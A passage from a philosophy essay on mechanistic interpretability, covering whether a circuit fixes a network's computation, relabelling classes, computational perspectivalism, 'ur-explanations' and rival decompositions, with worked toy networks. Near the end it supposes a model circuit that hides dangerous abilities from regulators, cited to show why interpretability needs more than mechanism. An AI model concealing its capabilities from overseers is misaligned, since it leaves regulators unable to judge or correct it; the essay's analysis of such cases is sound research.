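A third response is to accept the conclusion but point out how much a circuit still rules out. Sprevak's two-voltage gate has two inputs and one output, and we can label the voltages on each wire in two ways. The eight labellings give eight different functions, including AND, OR, NAND and NOR. No labelling gives any of the other eight functions of two inputs, such as XOR. If all three wires must use the same labels, only AND and OR remain.

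For the invented network, a researcher could similarly claim that it adds modulo 4 up to relabelling, provided the same labels apply to the inputs and the output. Multiplying the nonzero numbers modulo 5 fits this description. Subtracting modulo 4 does not, because the order of the inputs matters in subtraction and relabelling can't change that.

If the computations group states differently, the class has to include more than relabellings. For the three-range gate, it includes the three-valued function as well as AND and OR. In his master argument, Shagrir starts from such a class and uses content to choose one computation from it. A researcher who reports the whole class does not have to decide whether Shagrir is right.

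This makes the third response the easiest to defend, but the response is less informative when the class is larger. If every reversible map counts as a relabelling, then by Sutter and colleagues' theorem the class contains every algorithm for the task, provided the network is large enough and meets the theorem's other conditions. The researcher therefore has to say which maps she permits. Ma and Kanai might object that the computation is what all members of a class share. Where the members differ only in their labels, this is mostly a disagreement about the word "computation".

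### Whether a circuit account is too detailed

The opposite objection is that circuit accounts draw too many distinctions. *Same behavior, different mechanism* describes 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. They were trained to report whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, and all 30 are always right. A set of units counts as carrying the answer if it succeeds in more than 90 per cent of swaps. The smallest such set has two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

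The paper concludes that behaviour does not fix the circuit. But we can't infer that networks with circuits of different sizes perform different computations. The task requires only one bit of memory, which flips at each 1, and the networks may all flip such a bit but spread it over different numbers of units. The paper also describes a language model whose circuit, with the threshold at 95 per cent, grew from two components to three and then shrank back during the second half of training. By the paper's definition, this happens if the best pair's success rate merely dips to 95 per cent or below and recovers, and such a dip is hardly enough for a change of computation.

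A network adapted from an example in Geiger and colleagues shows which differences matter on which views. It receives two pairs of numbers, each number either 0 or 1, and decides whether both pairs match or both differ:

- a = |x₁ − x₂|
- b = |x₃ − x₄|
- y = max(0, |a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

The first hidden layer has four units, two for each distance, which work like h₁ and h₂ in the small network. The four units in the second hidden layer hold max(0, a − b), max(0, b − a), a and b. The output unit adds the first two and subtracts 0.99 times each of the other two. The answer is "yes" if y is 0 and "no" if it is positive. If only one pair matches, y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. If both match or both differ, y is 0.

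The table compares the mechanistic view that Coelho Mollo defends in *Against Computational Perspectivalism* with stricter and looser views. Each cell shows whether the altered network performs the same computation as the original. The answers are inferences from the views, because none of these philosophers discusses this network.

| Change to the network | Exact match of weights, unit by unit | Dewhurst | Coelho Mollo | Shagrir | Fresco, Artiga and Wolf |
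|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the hidden units along with their connections | different | same | same | same | same |
| Double one hidden unit's incoming weights and offset, and halve its outgoing weights | different | different | same | same | same |
| Round −0.99 to −1 | different | different | different | different | different |
| Swap the labels "yes" and "no" | same | same | same | different if y now represents something else | same unless the use of y changes |
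| Deploy the network for another purpose | same | same | same | depends on how the contents group the activations | depends on how the new function groups them |

Reordering the units within a hidden layer changes only the order in which the file lists them. Two hidden layers of four units each can be listed in 24 × 24 = 576 ways, and an account that compared weights position by position would treat the resulting files as different networks.

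Doubling doesn't change the output, as in the small network, because max(0, 2t) is twice max(0, t). The same is true for any positive number, so if activations are the physical states, Dewhurst has to recognise infinitely many computations here. He can accept this, as he does for gates with different voltages, but researchers comparing two trained networks would then almost never find that they perform the same computation.

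Rounding −0.99 to −1 makes y always 0, because |a − b| is never greater than a + b, so the network always answers "yes". Changing −0.99 to −0.9 is nine times as large a change, but every answer stays the same. The size of a difference in weights is therefore a poor guide to whether the computation has changed. A diagram with only components and arrows would not show the rounding, since no arrow disappears, so such a diagram can be too coarse even though a full list of weights is too fine.

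Swapping "yes" and "no" doesn't change the activations. Shagrir could say that it changes the computation, as he does when high and low voltages exchange meanings in the gate that controls an arm, but only if the outputs really represent something different after the swap.

A new deployment doesn't always change the computation, even for philosophers who look outside the network. Suppose a radio receiver uses the network to compare two bits as sent with the same bits as received. A "yes" now means that an even number of bits arrived damaged, but the task groups the activations as before. Now suppose the inputs can also be 2, so that y is 0.02 if one pair matches and the other differs by 2. If a new device ignores any y below 0.015, it groups 0.01 with 0, whereas the original device grouped 0.01 with 0.02. Shagrir could then say that the computation has changed if the contents follow the new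 grouping, and Fresco, Artiga and Wolf could say so if the function follows it.

Causal abstraction agrees with the Coelho Mollo column if the permitted maps include reordering, rescaling and relabelling. So a circuit account can avoid excessive detail by specifying which changes don't matter.

### Perspectivalism

Someone might conclude from all this that a network's computation depends on what we want to explain, a view called computational perspectivalism. Coelho Mollo traces one version to Carl Craver's work on mechanisms. We divide a laptop into transistors and memory to explain how it computes, but into fans and heat-generating parts to explain how it loses heat. Both divisions capture real causes, but our interests determine which one we use. Dewhurst applies this to computation, holding that a mechanism has the function of computing only where that function helps explain something.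 Schweizer goes further and denies that physical systems really compute, although he thinks it is often useful to say they do.

Coelho Mollo distinguishes thin perspectives from thick ones. A thin perspective requires only somebody's interest, so a philosopher can decide to treat a lamp as computing the identity function. If thin perspectives are enough, almost everything computes, and any system that computes one function correctly also miscomputes countless others that somebody might assign to it. A thick perspective includes a scientific community's theories, methods and standards. Scientists can use these to exclude the lamp, because treating it as a computer adds nothing to our knowledge of it, and to identify when a system has made a mistake.

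Coelho Mollo's main criticism of perspectivalism is a dilemma. If a perspective reveals facts that exist independently of it, perspectivalism is not a separate theory but becomes either a causal theory like Chalmers's or, if it includes objective purposes, the mechanistic theory he prefers. If there are no such facts, or we cannot know them, perspectivalists have to explain why computational descriptions predict so well. They also rule out in advance that minds work by computing, because computation would then depend on observers whose minds it was supposed to explain.

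The second part of the dilemma is weaker for artificial networks. People can take a perspective on a language model without circularity, unless their own minds also compute only relative to a perspective. Successful prediction also doesn't always favour one description. The two users of the invented network predict equally well, and its causal structure explains why both succeed. Someone could hold that this structure fixes a class of computations and that our purposes select one of them for an explanation. Coelho Mollo would probably call this a causal theory with a pragmatic choice added, but that wouldn't make the view false.

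He objects that causal theories leave no room for miscomputation. His own account appeals to purposes, and he says that an artefact's purpose can depend on what its designers and users intend and still be just as objective, because there are facts about what they intended. This helps more with a network's outputs than with its hidden units, because developers usually intend the network to do some task but seldom intend anything in particular for the hidden units.

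### Explanations already in the network

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that trained networks contain implicit explanations of their own behaviour that researchers can extract. These explanations exist before anyone looks for them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ideal version an ur-explanation, which accounts for the network's behaviour on certain inputs in terms of the structures it has learned.

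Every network also has a trivial explanation: the full record of its arithmetic from an input to an output. This record proves that the input gives the output, but it is too long to be illuminating. A better explanation is possible because a network that generalises has picked up regularities in its data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation explanatorily faithful if it closely matches the network's activations at each layer as well as its output. "It sorts the list" would not be a faithful explanation of a network that looks for repeats, even if sorting gave the same answers.

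They support this with the no-miracles argument from the philosophy of science, according to which the success of our best theories would be a miracle if they were not roughly true. They argue that networks predict new cases so well that their internal states probably correspond to things in the world. Similarly, they argue that an explanation probably comes close to the ur-explanation if it predicts a network's activations layer by layer and its states pass tests for being representations. They also conclude that ur-explanations are unique.

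The argument gives us reason to think there is structure to find, but does not show that this structure has a unique explanation. Both users of the invented network predict every activation, one by addition and the other by multiplication. Neither success is a miracle, since each account translates into the other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that the two users have found the same ur-explanation in different notations. But then the ur-explanation is only what the two accounts have in common, and finding it will not tell us whether the network adds or multiplies.

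They also accept that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and goals. They cite Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that one must also choose how to measure precision. This is compatible with the network having real structure, but harder to reconcile with a unique ur-explanation, because whether an explanation "closely matches" the activations depends on the same choices.

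Their definition of mechanistic interpretability requires explanations that trace causes step by step, which they contrast with explanations that appeal to a purpose, such as saying that the heart exists to pump blood. But they use "computation" to mean Marr's algorithmic and computational levels, and the computational level includes the goal of the computation. A purely causal explanation would therefore leave out part of what they mean by "computation".

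### Rival decompositions and levels

Williams and colleagues deny that a network has one true decomposition. They criticise the metaphor of "carving neural networks at their joints", which Sharkey and colleagues used in a 2025 survey of open problems. Biologists can treat a neurone's firing as a single step in one explanation and, in another, explain the firing by the opening and closing of ion channels. Neither level is more mechanistic or more real. Williams and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention in a given context. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) similarly treats descriptions at different scales as compatible, whether they refer to neurones, features, circuits or paths through a network's possible states.

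Accounts that seem to conflict can both be right if they describe a network at different levels, as with McCracken and colleagues' and Zhong and colleagues' accounts of modular addition. But the descriptions of the invented network as adding and as multiplying concern the same units at the same level. A pluralist can still accept both, but needs a different reason, such as that each description can be translated into the other.

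Even under pluralism, some disputes don't depend on the purpose of the explanation. For example, whether the first-layer activations of Zhong and colleagues' clock network form a disc is a factual question. Williams and colleagues can agree, because they require a decomposition to support successful predictions and interventions.

### What each kind of claim requires

Predicting the effect of an ablation requires knowing only the mechanism. In the network that compares two pairs, suppose we set the second-layer units that hold a and b to zero. The output is then |a − b|, so no answer changes as long as the inputs are 0 or 1. If they can also be 2, the answer for a = 2 and b = 1 changes from "yes" to "no". We can work this out without deciding whether the network compares objects or detects transmission errors. The same is true of predicting the effect of a patch, finding a smaller circuit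 with the same outputs, or checking whether rounding the weights does any harm.

Saying that two networks use the same algorithm requires a rule about which differences to ignore. Calling a network's output a mistake requires a claim about what the network should have done.

Saying what a network represents requires still more, as research on truth in language models illustrates. Williams and colleagues recount how Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to read from a model's activations whether a statement was true. Levinstein and Herrmann found that the probes often relied on something that only correlated with truth in the training examples. Marks and Tegmark then found directions in which they could push the activations to make models treat false statements as true, and true ones as false. That result supports predictions about the effects of pushing in those directions. Saying that a direction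 represents truth, rather than something that usually accompanies it, also requires a theory of what gives a state its content. Saying that the model believes the statement requires a theory of belief as well.

Williams and colleagues also imagine three circuits that withhold information. One hides dangerous abilities from regulators, one withholds public figures' home addresses, and one withholds a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and tells them to get emergency care. They warn that standard methods might label all three as the same deceptive mechanism. A researcher who knew only the mechanism could predict what each model would reveal with its circuit disabled. To decide which circuit to disable, she would also need to know what the information was, who was asking for it and whether they had a right to it.
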